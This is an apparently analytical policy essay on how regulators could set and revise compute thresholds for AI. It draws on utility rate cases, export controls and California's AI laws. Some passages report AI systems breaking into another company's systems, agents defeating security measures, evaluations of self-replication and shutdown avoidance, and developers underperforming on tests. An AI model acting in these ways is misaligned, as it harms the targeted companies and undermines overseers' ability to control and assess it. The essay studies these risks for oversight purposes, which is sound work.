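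Sharkey, an economist at the FCC, describes a conflict between openness and accuracy that an AI regulator would also face. Outsiders can fully check a model that uses only public data, but a model that uses confidential prices may be more accurate. Telephone companies bought switches at large discounts that they had promised the manufacturers not to reveal, so modellers had to estimate the discounts indirectly. In rate cases, protective orders often address this problem by letting the other side's experts see confidential data if they promise not to disclose or reuse it.

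### Verizon v. FCC

The FCC applied the same forward-looking approach to the prices that local companies charged competitors to lease parts of their networks. State commissions set the actual prices. The local companies argued that the method was unlawful and too complicated to be practical, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in 2002 in *Verizon v. FCC*.

The Court found that the state proceedings were "surprisingly smooth-running affairs". The local companies and their competitors typically presented conflicting models with expert testimony, and commissioners took some predictions from each. New York's commission based its estimate for customer lines on fibre-optic cable, even though competitors argued that copper was cheaper for voice calls. The Court accepted that "battles of experts are bound to be part of any ratesetting scheme", and thought the FCC could reasonably prefer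 a method that did not give the local companies the advantage of using their own accounts.

The Court also checked one of the companies' main comparisons, between their $180 billion estimate for an efficient new network and the $342 billion investment recorded in their accounts. The $342 billion ignored depreciation. After subtracting it and adding a generous allowance for working capital, the Court got $188 billion, less than 5 percent above the companies' estimate. It added that the estimate was too low because it left out equipment for more advanced services.

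The Court asked only whether the FCC's choice of method was reasonable, and left it to economists and regulators to decide which method was best. Courts can therefore catch an unexplained number or a comparison that leaves out depreciation, but the regulator has to test whether a forecast is any good.

### Questioning experts together

Australian courts and tribunals developed concurrent evidence, informally called hot-tubbing, as an alternative to cross-examining experts one at a time. Experts on the same subject meet without lawyers and write a joint report stating where they agree, where they differ and why. At the hearing they take the oath together. The judge leads a discussion in which the experts can question each other, and the lawyers ask their questions afterwards.

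England piloted the method at civil courts in Manchester, and the legal scholar Hazel Genn evaluated the pilot in 2012. The judges involved liked it and thought it saved time, but only a few cases had used it. In a 2005 study, members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal were also mostly favourable. Neither study could show whether judges reached the right answer more often. Still, a joint report would suit AI thresholds because it would reveal before the hearing whether two experts are arguing about the same forecast.

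In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more formal version, which became known as the science court. Advocates for each side would present evidence on a disputed scientific question and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields. The panel would publish its findings of fact and leave the policy decision to elected officials. In 1976, a presidential advisory group recommended testing the idea. The next year, Minnesota's governor offered a science court to farmers who feared the health effects of a new power line, but the two sides never agreed on its terms.

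Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so cleanly. A panel that reports "no proven danger" has already decided how much proof to require, and that decision depends on how bad it would be to miss a danger. The objection is much weaker if the panel reports a probability distribution instead of a verdict, because legislators can then apply their own ratio between the harms of undercoverage and overcoverage, as in the unequal-error rule.

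### Making each side name a number

In ordinary arbitration, a party that expects the arbitrator to split the difference has a reason to exaggerate. Final-offer arbitration removes that reason by making the arbitrator choose one side's number. A side that asks for too much is likely to lose, so both have a reason to move towards what they think the arbitrator considers fair. American baseball clubs and players have settled salaries this way since 1974.

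The economist Henry Farber showed in 1980 why the offers usually don't meet. Suppose one side proposes a low threshold *a*, the other proposes a high threshold *b*, and the arbitrator picks whichever is closer to a preferred value that the sides don't know. The low offer wins if that value is below the midpoint, (*a* + *b*)/2. If this happens with probability *F*, the average result is *a* × *F* + *b* × (1 − *F*). Raising *b* gives the high side a better result if it wins but makes a win less likely, and lowering *a* does the same for the low side.

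Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill worked out the gap between the two sides' offers in 1983. If neither side minds risk, each wins half the time, and the gap is one divided by the height, at its middle, of the probability curve for the arbitrator's preferred threshold. For a bell curve, that is about 2.5 standard deviations. If both sides think the curve is centred on 10^25.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 powers of ten, they will offer about 10^24.9 and 10^26.1, which differ by a factor of 18. Halving their uncertainty about the arbitrator would reduce the factor to about four. Parties who dislike risk also make more moderate offers.

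The evidence that final-offer arbitration encourages settlement is weak. Orley Ashenfelter and colleagues (1992) found in bargaining experiments that people failed to agree at least as often under it as under ordinary arbitration. The United States has used final-offer arbitration since 2022 for disputes between insurers and doctors over certain medical bills. Officials expected about 22,000 disputes in the first year, but the Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that parties had filed almost 490,000 in fifteen months.

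In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator also has to choose a bad number if both offers are bad. The FCC's much better cost model combined parts from three rivals, which this method would have prohibited. A regulator could use the method for a minor input, such as the share of chips used for training, but it would be a poor way to choose the threshold itself.

Many rate cases end in a negotiated settlement that the commission approves. Stephen Littlechild, who designed BT's first price cap, found that settlements between Florida's utilities and the state's consumer advocate had produced most of the savings from rate reductions. Florida's consumers had an experienced representative at the negotiations, but the people most at risk from an AI model would probably lack one. The parties to an AI hearing could still save time by agreeing on facts, such as how many operations the largest training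 runs used.

### Delay, money and bias

A hearing can take far too long. In 1959 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a standard for peanut butter, and the main dispute became whether peanut butter should contain at least 90 or 87 percent peanuts. The hearings produced more than 7,700 pages of transcript, and the 90 percent rule took effect only in 1971. If AI training efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given capability falls more than 500,000-fold in twelve years.

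Legislatures limit delay in rate cases by setting deadlines, often of less than a year. In some states the utility's proposed prices take effect if the commission misses the deadline, so the commission has a reason to hurry but the utility doesn't. For an AI threshold, the regulator's draft number could take effect automatically if the hearing ran past its deadline. Developers who thought the number too low would gain nothing by prolonging the hearing. The regulator can also limit cross-examination to disputed facts and handle the rest in writing.

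A small public-interest group also can't match an AI developer's spending on experts. California's utility commission reduces this imbalance by ordering utilities to reimburse groups that make a substantial contribution to its decisions, and the utilities recover the cost from customers. But the groups receive the money only afterwards, so they need other funds to take part. An AI regulator could charge developers a fee and pay part of it in advance to a public advocate.

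Each side also chooses experts who already agree with it. American federal judges may appoint their own experts, but only about a fifth of those who answered a 1993 Federal Judicial Center survey had ever done so. In a well-known exception, Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists in 1996 to review claims that silicone breast implants caused disease. Two years later they reported no convincing link between the implants and the immune-system diseases in question. Court-appointed experts can have strong opinions too, and a judge may trust them too much, so the parties should be able to question them.

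When each side brings two expert witnesses, the field can look evenly divided even if all the witnesses are honest and 95 percent of specialists agree with one side. A regulator can correct for this by also surveying specialists who have no part in the case. In AI, the survey may confirm that the field is badly divided, as existing expert panels suggest, but the regulator would then know this rather than infer it from the number of witnesses on each side.

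### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether careful argument would bring the concerned and sceptical groups described earlier closer together. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read background material, wrote forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

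| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants said even these small changes were not due to the arguments they heard. The sample was small, and the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the result is weak evidence of how ordinary experts would respond. But it makes the dispute hard to explain as ignorance of the other side's case.

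The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Each participant estimated the risk of catastrophe if the answer was yes and if it was no. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public collection of the project's data and code, includes these forecasts, so anyone can check how much each answer should change each participant's estimate.

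On average, the participants expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. A "yes" could shift opinions much more, because the average includes the likelier outcomes that change little. The groups were much closer on what would happen over the next thousand years. The median sceptic saw a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that period, and the median concerned participant saw 40 percent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon things could go wrong, as 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also suggests.

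A hearing is unlikely to do better at getting experts to agree on the chance of catastrophe, but it doesn't need to. A threshold depends on forecasts for the next year or two, and many of the questions behind those forecasts, such as how fast training methods are improving, will be answered in that time.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside review of a developer's safety claims is the closest thing in AI today to rebuttal testimony. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misalignment (the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend) into eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. A critic can accept one claim and dispute the next, much as an opposing expert can in a rate case.

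Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's October review of that case, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

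The reason the models are safe matters for a threshold because it affects how long a regulator can rely on a low risk rating. If they are safe because they are weak, the rating will stop being valid as they improve, whereas good safeguards might keep stronger models safe too. A regulator who knew only that both sides rated the risk as low would not know that they disagreed about the reason.

Jurkovic and colleagues had less access than an expert in a rate case would get. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or blacked out any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments, none of which altered their conclusions. But because Anthropic had a veto, outsiders can't tell from a published review how often reviewers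 reach harsher conclusions that never appear.

Reviewers had better access in other cases. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) received nonpublic parts of a report on sabotage risk, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), from the following month, came closer to a real exchange. It found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response to the review process, so METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one in May, and explained how they differed.

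In November, METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research after seeing a private version and extensive nonpublic data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact nonpublic information from the review, but METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether it mattered to the findings.

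These reviews show that an outside expert with access to a company's evidence can find weaknesses that matter to a threshold, but the reviews depend on the company's consent. A regulator could prohibit vetoes and require developers to answer reasonable questions and respond publicly to each unresolved criticism.

### A hearing to set an AI threshold

A threshold hearing could combine the data requests of a rate case, the FCC's open model and the joint report used in concurrent evidence. The parties would include developers, a publicly funded advocate and the regulator's staff, who would build their own forecasting model. The hearing would examine the forecasts, but the legislature would decide beforehand how much worse it is for a threshold to cover too little than too much.

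Each side would file a probability distribution for the danger point (the training compute at which danger begins) as of the date the threshold takes effect, the data and code behind that distribution, and a list of predictions that the regulator can score before the next review. Experts bound by confidentiality could inspect trade secrets, and a closed session could cover details that might help someone build a weapon.

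The predictions are useful only if the experts disagree about them. In the earlier example, one expert centres the danger point on 10^25 operations and the other on 10^27. An outside laboratory designs a warning test that is easier than any dangerous task. The more worried expert gives an 80 percent chance that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations will pass it within a year, and the other gives 30 percent. The regulator gives both experts equal weight at first. Once the result is known, it multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to that result, then rescales the weights to add up to 100 percent.

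| Result after one year | Weight of the more worried expert | Threshold with a 10% chance that danger begins below it |
|---|---|---|
| Before any result | 50% | 10^24.6 |
| A model passes the test | 73% | 10^24.5 |
| No model passes the test | 22% | 10^24.9 |

One result changes the threshold only a little, but a second could change it much more. If another, unrelated prediction with the same probabilities also failed to come true, the worried expert would keep less than 8 percent of the weight, and the threshold would jump to 10^26.0. Two missed predictions are weak evidence for such a large reduction in coverage. The regulator could guarantee every credible expert at least 20 percent of the weight, which would hold the threshold at 10^25.0 until more results arrived. It should also avoid counting closely related predictions as independent.

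Scoring predictions in this way partly addresses the doubt about whether regulators can learn anything about long-term danger from experts' accuracy on short-term questions. The warning test bears directly on an expert's reasons for choosing a danger point, whereas a question about carbon capture would not. The link is still a matter of judgement, so the experts should have to explain it in their joint report before the results come in. If two experts make the same predictions about every warning test, but one expects danger to begin at a hundred times more compute than the other does, that expert should have to explain why.

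Developers could also influence the results. A company that wanted a higher threshold could delay releasing a small but capable model until after the scoring date, or put little effort into testing it. An outside laboratory should therefore run the tests, and the regulator should include unreleased models. The regulator should also give little weight to any prediction that one of the parties can make come true.

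## When and how often to revise a threshold

Even if a hearing has tested a threshold well, the forecasts behind it start to go out of date before it takes effect. A regulator can plan for this by giving the threshold a fixed term, reviewing it regularly, revising it when certain events occur, adjusting it automatically by formula, or combining these methods.

The table compares the schedules using invented figures. In this example, danger begins at 10^26 operations today, and that point falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for gains in training efficiency. The regulator wrongly expects it to fall only threefold a year. The last column shows how far the threshold is above the danger point, in powers of ten, averaged over two years.

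| Schedule | When the number changes | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | After two years | 1.0 |
| Regular review | Every year, to the correct value | 0.5 |
| Event trigger | Whenever the error reaches half a power of ten | 0.25 |
| Formula | Continuously, falling threefold a year | 0.52 |
| Formula and yearly review | Continuously, with a correction every year | 0.26 |

In this example, a formula with a badly wrong growth rate does about as well as a yearly review, and using them together cuts the error in half. The event trigger does best only because the example assumes that someone notices the error at once. The figure for the yearly review also assumes that the regulator changes the threshold immediately. Regulators have often failed to notice errors or change thresholds promptly.

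Frequent revision makes it harder for companies to plan. With price caps, it also weakens the incentive to cut costs, because a company keeps its savings for less time, but AI thresholds don't have this problem. A developer planning a training run mainly needs to know which duties will apply to the resulting model. That justifies giving several months' notice of a change, but not fixing the threshold for several years, except perhaps where a duty requires expensive construction, such as a more secure data centre.

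### Ofgem's eight-year price controls

Ofgem used to set network companies' prices for five years at a time. For the price controls that began in 2013 and 2015, it chose eight years, hoping that companies would plan further ahead and invest in ideas that take longer to pay off. It therefore had to forecast their spending and cost of capital three years further ahead.

Ofgem updated the allowance for interest on debt each year, using a ten-year average of corporate bond yields, but it fixed the return for shareholders at between 6 and 7 percent above inflation for the full eight years. Interest rates then stayed lower than Ofgem had assumed. The annual updates passed much of the benefit on debt to customers, while shareholders kept the benefit from their fixed return.

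In 2017 the consumer organisation Citizens Advice calculated that energy networks would make £7.5 billion in unjustified profit over the eight-year price control, mainly because Ofgem had overestimated their costs and the risk to their investors. The companies disputed the figure. On Citizens Advice's estimate, the excess profit averaged about £940 million a year, so a five-year control would have limited it to about £4.7 billion if Ofgem had then corrected the whole error.

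Ofgem had planned a review halfway through the period, but only of what the companies had to deliver. In 2018 it considered widening the review of electricity distribution to include the companies' returns. Although it had evidence of an error, it decided against this because changing the agreed terms could damage investors' confidence.

Ofgem returned to five-year controls for those that began in 2021 and 2023. It also began adjusting part of the shareholders' return each year as interest rates changed. It added many more reopeners, which are clauses that allow a decision to change early if a stated event occurs. Another mechanism returns part of the money to customers if a company's profits rise more than about three percentage points above the expected level. This resembles the sharing rule that the FCC abolished for telephone companies in 1997.

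Indexation worked for debt because anyone can look up bond yields. A regulator could likewise index a relative threshold to the size of the largest training run, once developers report it. But there is no published figure for the point at which models become dangerous, so a formula for a danger threshold has to rely on an estimate of efficiency gains and needs regular correction.

### Reopening a decision early

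In August 1994 Littlechild, the electricity regulator, announced new price caps for the twelve regional electricity companies in England and Wales. The companies had to cut distribution prices by 11 to 17 percent in April 1995, then keep annual price rises at least 2 percentage points below inflation until 2000. Their share prices rose after the announcement, which suggested that investors had expected stricter caps.

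That December the conglomerate Trafalgar House made a hostile bid for one of the twelve, Northern Electric. Northern defended itself by promising its shareholders cash and other benefits worth about £5 a share. A company that could afford this under the new cap evidently had more room to cut prices than Littlechild had forecast.

On 7 March 1995, less than four weeks before the caps were due to begin, Littlechild announced that he was considering tightening them. Electricity shares fell sharply. Trading in the government's last large holdings in two power generators had begun only the day before, and buyers complained that nobody had warned them.

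Littlechild kept the April 1995 cuts. In July he added a second cut of 10 to 13 percent for April 1996 and raised X to 3 starting the following year. For a company near the middle of both ranges, the original decision would have lowered prices by about 21 percent relative to inflation by the last year of the control, while the revised decision lowered them by about 30 percent.

The case for reopening was strong, because the new evidence came from a company's own conduct and pointed to a large error. But Littlechild had not published any trigger beforehand, so investors had to allow that he might reopen the next settlement too, without knowing what would prompt it.

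The lasting damage seems to have been limited. American utilities and other buyers took over most of the twelve companies within the next few years, so they probably did not expect the regulator to take away all the profits. Public anger about those profits continued, and in 1997 a new government imposed a one-off tax of about £5.2 billion on privatised utilities, including the electricity companies. If the regulator had left a known error alone, investors would not necessarily have had more certainty, because politicians could still have corrected it more crudely.

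An AI regulator can publish in advance the findings that could trigger a review of its threshold, so that developers know what they are. These might include a model below the threshold passing a warning test, or a disclosure that many leading models used less computation than the law assumes.

### Reviewing broadband without revising the benchmark

The FCC's benchmark for what speed counts as broadband is a good test of regular review. A 1996 law required the agency to examine regularly whether advanced telecommunications were reaching all Americans in a reasonable and timely way, and in 2008 Congress made the review annual. If the FCC finds that they are not, it must act immediately to speed up deployment. That finding depends on the benchmark.

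| Year adopted | Download speed | Upload speed | Time until the next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 200 kbps | 200 kbps | 11 years |
| 2010 | 4 Mbps | 1 Mbps | Under 5 years |
| 2015 | 25 Mbps | 3 Mbps | 9 years |
| 2024 | 100 Mbps | 20 Mbps | – |

In 1999 the FCC reasoned that 200 kbps would let people change web pages about as fast as they turn the pages of a book. It kept that speed in its next four reports, the last in 2008, by which time many households were watching video online. After 2015 it kept the 25 Mbps (25,000 kbps) benchmark in five more reports. Each time the agency complied with the law, which required it to conduct an inquiry and make a finding but did not require it to update the benchmark.

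An agency may also have reasons to leave an old benchmark alone. When the FCC raised its broadband benchmark to 25 Mbps, it found that 55 million Americans, or 17 percent of the population, lacked broadband. A higher benchmark makes deployment look worse and gives the agency more grounds to intervene, so commissioners who disagree about intervening are likely to disagree about the benchmark too. The FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed 100 Mbps in July 2022. The commission had two members from each party until September 2023, and it adopted the new speed in March 2024.

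A stronger duty would change what happens when nobody acts. For example, a law could make the staff's recommended number take effect after 90 days unless the commissioners vote for a different number and explain why. Opponents of a change would then need a majority to block it, whereas under the FCC's system its supporters needed a majority to adopt it.

### Export limits on computer performance

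The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the American limit on exporting fast computers. The government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export those above a certain level. Like training compute, MTOPS is only a proxy for what someone could do with the hardware, and limits based on either measure quickly become outdated.

From 1996 the limits depended on the destination, so the figures from that year on are those for a group of about fifty countries that included China, India and Russia. The earlier figures come from the general definition of a supercomputer.

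| Announced | Level for military buyers (MTOPS) | Level for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 195 | 195 |
| Early 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| October 1995, in force from 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The level for military buyers rose 95-fold in the six years from January 1996, slightly more than doubling each year on average. Most of that increase came in five steps over thirty months, because the government had left the 1996 figures unchanged for more than three years while ordinary computers caught up with them.

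Congress slowed the process further. Under a 1997 law, exporters had to notify the government before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any of the fifty countries. To raise that level, the president had to send Congress a justification and wait 180 days. Apple released its Power Mac G4 desktop in autumn 1999, during one of these waits. It was above the old level but below the new one, and Apple advertised it as a personal computer that the government classed as a weapon. In 2000 Congress shortened the wait to 60 days.

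The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, thought officials were raising the limits without enough analysis. In 1998 it found that they had not properly assessed what countries of concern could do with the faster machines. They had relied on an outside study's conclusion that computers up to a certain speed were too widespread to control, but the GAO found little evidence for this in the study. In 2002 it criticised the justification for the 190,000 MTOPS limit on similar grounds, including its thin treatment of military uses.

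In December 2000, the GAO called the US system of export controls on high-performance computers ineffective because buyers could link many computers, each below the limit, into a cluster as powerful as a machine above it. Changing the limit could not fix that. A compute threshold for AI has a similar weakness because it counts operations one model at a time, so developers can get around it through distillation.

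In 2006 the government replaced the old measure with adjusted peak performance, which counts only high-precision floating-point operations and gives each processor a weight. Vector processors, which supercomputer makers used for heavy scientific work, get a weight of 0.9, and other processors get 0.3. A cluster of common chips therefore scores much lower than a purpose-built supercomputer with the same raw speed. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, or trillion weighted operations per second. By then, officials had spent more than ten years updating the limit under the old measure, which the GAO had called outdated for at least five years.

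Officials raised the export limits largely because they could no longer control machines that anyone could buy, not because those machines had become harmless. AI regulators may face the same pressure once cheaper training makes a low threshold impractical to enforce. A regulator who raises the threshold for that reason should state it, so that nobody takes the increase as evidence of safety.

### California's yearly review

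California's SB 53 provides for a regular review. Under the State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and recommend whether to update three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The duty has no end date, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports. The department has to take five things into account:

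1. Thresholds in international standards and federal law. It must adopt a federal definition as far as that fits the purposes of the California law.
2. The views of academics, companies, the open-source community and governments.
3. Whether developers can tell, before training or deployment, that the law will cover them.
4. How simple the test is.
5. Whether outsiders can verify the result.

The last three criteria favour training compute, and none of the five is about how many dangerous models the definition would miss. Under the statute, the department must also keep the definition on models "at the frontier", so a recommendation to cover dangerous models behind the frontier would be hard to justify. The threshold could still go down. If many of Anthropic's leading models used less than 10^26 operations, as McCandlish said, a definition meant to cover the frontier needs a lower number.

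The California Department of Technology's evidence also risked being out of date, because it accepted public comments only until 1 June 2026, seven months before its deadline. It told contributors not to include confidential information and said it would publish every response under the contributor's name, so a developer could hardly use a public comment to disclose the training compute of an unreleased model.

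Much of the most relevant news came after the comments closed. That summer OpenAI ran a security evaluation with too few safeguards, and its models compromised another AI company's systems. Other developers then found similar incidents, as Matias and Zhang (2026) recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. Matias and Zhang were more worried by a June demonstration at the University of Toronto, where researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. They want independent reporting of incidents that involve open models and AI agents, because a law that covers only frontier models would miss many of them. A yearly review that relied on frontier developers' reports would have the same gap.

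California's lawmakers considered letting officials change the threshold themselves. A version of the vetoed SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, subject to a board's approval, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law kept the yearly review but left every change to the legislature.

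### An unscheduled review overtakes the scheduled one

Events prompted a faster review in California. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom issued in September, cited apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons. It also cited AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security measures. The governor asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, and the state published their report on 18 November, about six weeks before the Department of Technology's first recommendation was due.

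According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report proposes, besides a new definition, that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. It also proposes independent testing throughout training and deployment, wider incident reporting, emergency shutdown orders, and a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said the next day that he would work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations.

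The ASSURE Act (AB 1), introduced on 7 December, would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that supports the bill. Based on Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2026, the change could roughly triple the number of models covered.

AB 1 would also change which developers owe the strictest duties. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the test would be whether a developer spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, instead of whether it has $500 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no sales would no longer be exempt. Developers would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were in imminent danger.

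Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced the bill, argues that it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including OpenAI's, met SB 53's test for a report to the government. Most of what the public knows about them comes from the companies' voluntary disclosures. This uncertainty affects any later review of the compute threshold. If the definition of a reportable incident excludes the incidents that matter, the state could receive few reports and wrongly conclude that covered models are safe.

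SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit the share of computing power that the largest laboratories can spend on building more capable systems. California's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Companies would have to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their computing power between research, safety work and customers. Before imposing a limit, the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

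AB 1 would set another fixed threshold in statute, which the legislature would have to vote again to change. Under SB 27, an agency could keep its limits up to date, but it might have to justify four decisions a year, and companies would have only a few months of certainty about how they could use their chips. Limits on research are a much heavier burden than reporting requirements, so they need more careful findings. Mowshowitz would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks self-improving AI could be close enough to justify the risk.

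The unscheduled review was quick, with less than three and a half months between the start of September and the introduction of the bills. But it began only after serious incidents had become public. The yearly review is still useful for catching changes that don't make the news, such as a slow fall in the compute needed for a dangerous capability.

### How far the frontier moves between reviews

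A California bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted for it to take effect sooner. Comments the Department of Technology received by 1 June 2026 would therefore affect the law nineteen months later at the earliest. The table shows how much would change over that period and others if current estimates held.

| Interval | Growth in the largest training run, at 5-fold a year | Fall in compute needed for the same capability, at 3-fold a year | The same fall, at 10-fold a year |
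|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (SB 27's adjustments) | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months (SB 53's reviews) | 5 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| 19 months (comments to new law) | 13 times | 5.7 times | 38 times |
| 5 years (Ofgem's current term) | 3,125 times | 243 times | 100,000 times |

The time horizons that METR measures have also been growing about tenfold a year. The five-year figures show why utility regulators' usual terms are far too long for an AI threshold, but they are not predictions, since nobody can confidently extend these trends that far.

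A regulator can estimate the best interval between revisions from the costs of error and revision. Suppose the right threshold moves *r* powers of ten a year, an error of one power of ten does harm *u* per year, and each revision costs *k*, including companies' costs of changing their plans. If the regulator corrects the threshold every *T* years, the average error is *rT*/2. The total cost per year is *urT*/2 + *k*/*T*, which is lowest when *T* = √(2*k*/*ur*). Because of the square root, if the right threshold moves four times as fast, the regulator needs to revise it only twice as often.

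A telephone price cap with an X of 6.5 falls 6.5 percent a year relative to inflation. On a logarithmic scale, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls about 34 times as fast if it drops tenfold a year, and about 16 times as fast if it drops threefold. If five years suits the price cap, and the harm from errors bears the same ratio to the burden of revision in both fields, the formula gives an interval of about ten months for the faster rate and fifteen for the slower one. California's yearly interval is within that range. If errors in AI do more harm relative to the burden of revision, as they probably do when the threshold triggers only reports, the interval should be shorter.

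The delay before a revision takes effect can matter more than the interval between reviews. With a delay of *d* years and *T* years between reviews, the average error rises to *r*(*d* + *T*/2), where *r* is the yearly fall in powers of ten. With yearly reviews, a nineteen-month delay and a tenfold yearly fall, the average error is about 2.1 powers of ten, which leaves the threshold more than 100 times too high. Halving the delay would reduce the error to 1.3, whereas reviewing every six months would reduce it only to 1.8. A state that wants its threshold to keep up would therefore gain more by letting an agency change the number than by asking the agency for advice more often.

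When a threshold will take effect only after a long delay, lawmakers can set it for the period when it will apply. Suppose danger began at 10^26 operations when Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, and a new threshold would be in force for the whole of 2028. If undercoverage is nine times as harmful as overcoverage, the unequal-error rule allows the threshold to be too high for only a tenth of that year. The right threshold is then the danger point expected in late November 2028, nearly two years after the bill's introduction. With efficiency tripling each year, that is about 10^25.1, close to the bill's 10^25. With tenfold annual growth, it is about 10^24.

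## How companies can capture the forecast and the threshold

Capture means steering a regulator's decisions toward a private interest and away from the public one. Every review of a threshold gives the companies subject to it another chance to do this. A company can lobby for a different threshold directly, or it can influence the forecast used to set the threshold, as a utility can by giving its commission a high projection of demand. In the second case, the regulator may set the threshold the company wants without feeling any pressure.

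### How capture works

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) treated regulation as something an industry obtains from politicians in return for votes and money. One of its tests looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were supposed to protect roads, and states with better roads did tend to allow heavier trucks. But limits also tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. The best evidence of political favour is a donation, payment or promised job followed by a decision that the giver wanted and the public record doesn't support.

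A company can also profit from what legislators don't know. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models an agency that sometimes discovers that a company's costs are low, which the legislature learns only if the agency reports it. The company therefore has a reason to reward the agency for keeping quiet. Suppose an AI agency learns that a model below the threshold has passed a test for a dangerous ability, and the developer would save $50 million if nobody reported this. Suppose also that, because bribery is illegal and favours are an inefficient substitute, each dollar of benefit to an official costs the developer five dollars. The developer can then offer the official a benefit worth at most $10 million, perhaps a future job.

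The legislature can respond by making an honest report worth at least $10 million to the official, which is hard to arrange, or by reducing what the developer has at stake. A developer therefore has less reason to capture a threshold that triggers only reports than one that triggers a pause. A test result that the agency held and the legislature never received would be evidence of this kind of capture.

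In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) described how companies can influence a rule openly, by submitting more material than other groups can review. American agencies that ignore a significant comment on a draft rule can lose in court, so a company has a strong incentive to submit everything it has. Groups with small budgets stop reading, and the agency spends its time on points that only industry raised. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) examined 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry filed about 81 percent of the comments, while public interest groups filed about 4 percent and did not comment at all on roughly half of the rules. To show that the volume of material changed a rule, a critic would have to compare the draft with the final version and trace the changes to material that nobody else had examined.

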